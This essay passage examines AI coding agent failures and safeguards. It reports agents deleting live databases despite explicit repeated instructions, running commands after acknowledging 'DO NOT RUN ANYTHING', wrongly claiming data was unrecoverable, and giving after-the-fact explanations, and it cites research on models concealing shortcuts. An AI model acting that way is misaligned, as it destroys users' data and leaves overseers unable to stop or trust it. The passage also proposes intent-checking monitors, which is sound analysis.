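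The record with coding agents so far supports the sceptic. Lemkin's loss made headlines in July 2025, yet nine months later one command could still immediately delete a Railway customer's data, even after the complaint of 13 April. Railway changed the rule within days of a very public failure. A regulator can make all stock exchanges adopt a fix, but nothing obliges other cloud companies to copy Railway's.

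But agent operators can test their safeguards without waiting for a disaster. A company can copy its database, run an agent on the copy, and try to restore it the same afternoon, whereas an exchange can't crash the real market to test a halt. Small software failures are also common and mostly reversible, so engineers can learn from them without serious harm. The sceptic's objection is much stronger for weapons, since the first flash war might kill thousands of people before anyone could write a better rule.

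### Agents that can explain and obey

An optimist might reply that AI agents need fewer mechanical checks than trading programs did. An agent can answer questions about what it is doing and follow instructions it has never seen before, including a plain-English instruction to stop, whereas Knight's router could not.

The agents' explanations are less reliable than they sound. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That guess is a useful lead for an investigator, but the agent gave this account after the event, in answer to an angry question, and it doesn't prove what caused the deletion. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and Lemkin might have lost the data by believing it. IT Brew also cites April 2025 research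 by Anthropic, which found that reasoning models often don't disclose that they used outside help or took shortcuts.

Instructions have also failed to stop agents. Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do what it did. Crane's post describes an earlier case in which a user of the same coding tool typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. Summer Yue's messages didn't stop the agent in her inbox either.

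These are cases that made the news, and nobody has counted the times an agent stopped when told to. AI companies have since released much more capable models, which may well obey more reliably. But if a company's agents face 1,000 risky decisions a day and follow the rules in 99.99% of them, they will still break a rule about once every ten days.

The optimist is right that language gives operators new options. Before it acts, an agent can state what it intends to do and what effect it expects, and a separate program can compare that statement with the command. If the agent writes that it is deleting a test volume but the volume holds live data, the program can block the command. An operator can also ask a misbehaving agent to save its work during a short grace period, as long as the system automatically revokes the agent's access when the period ends.
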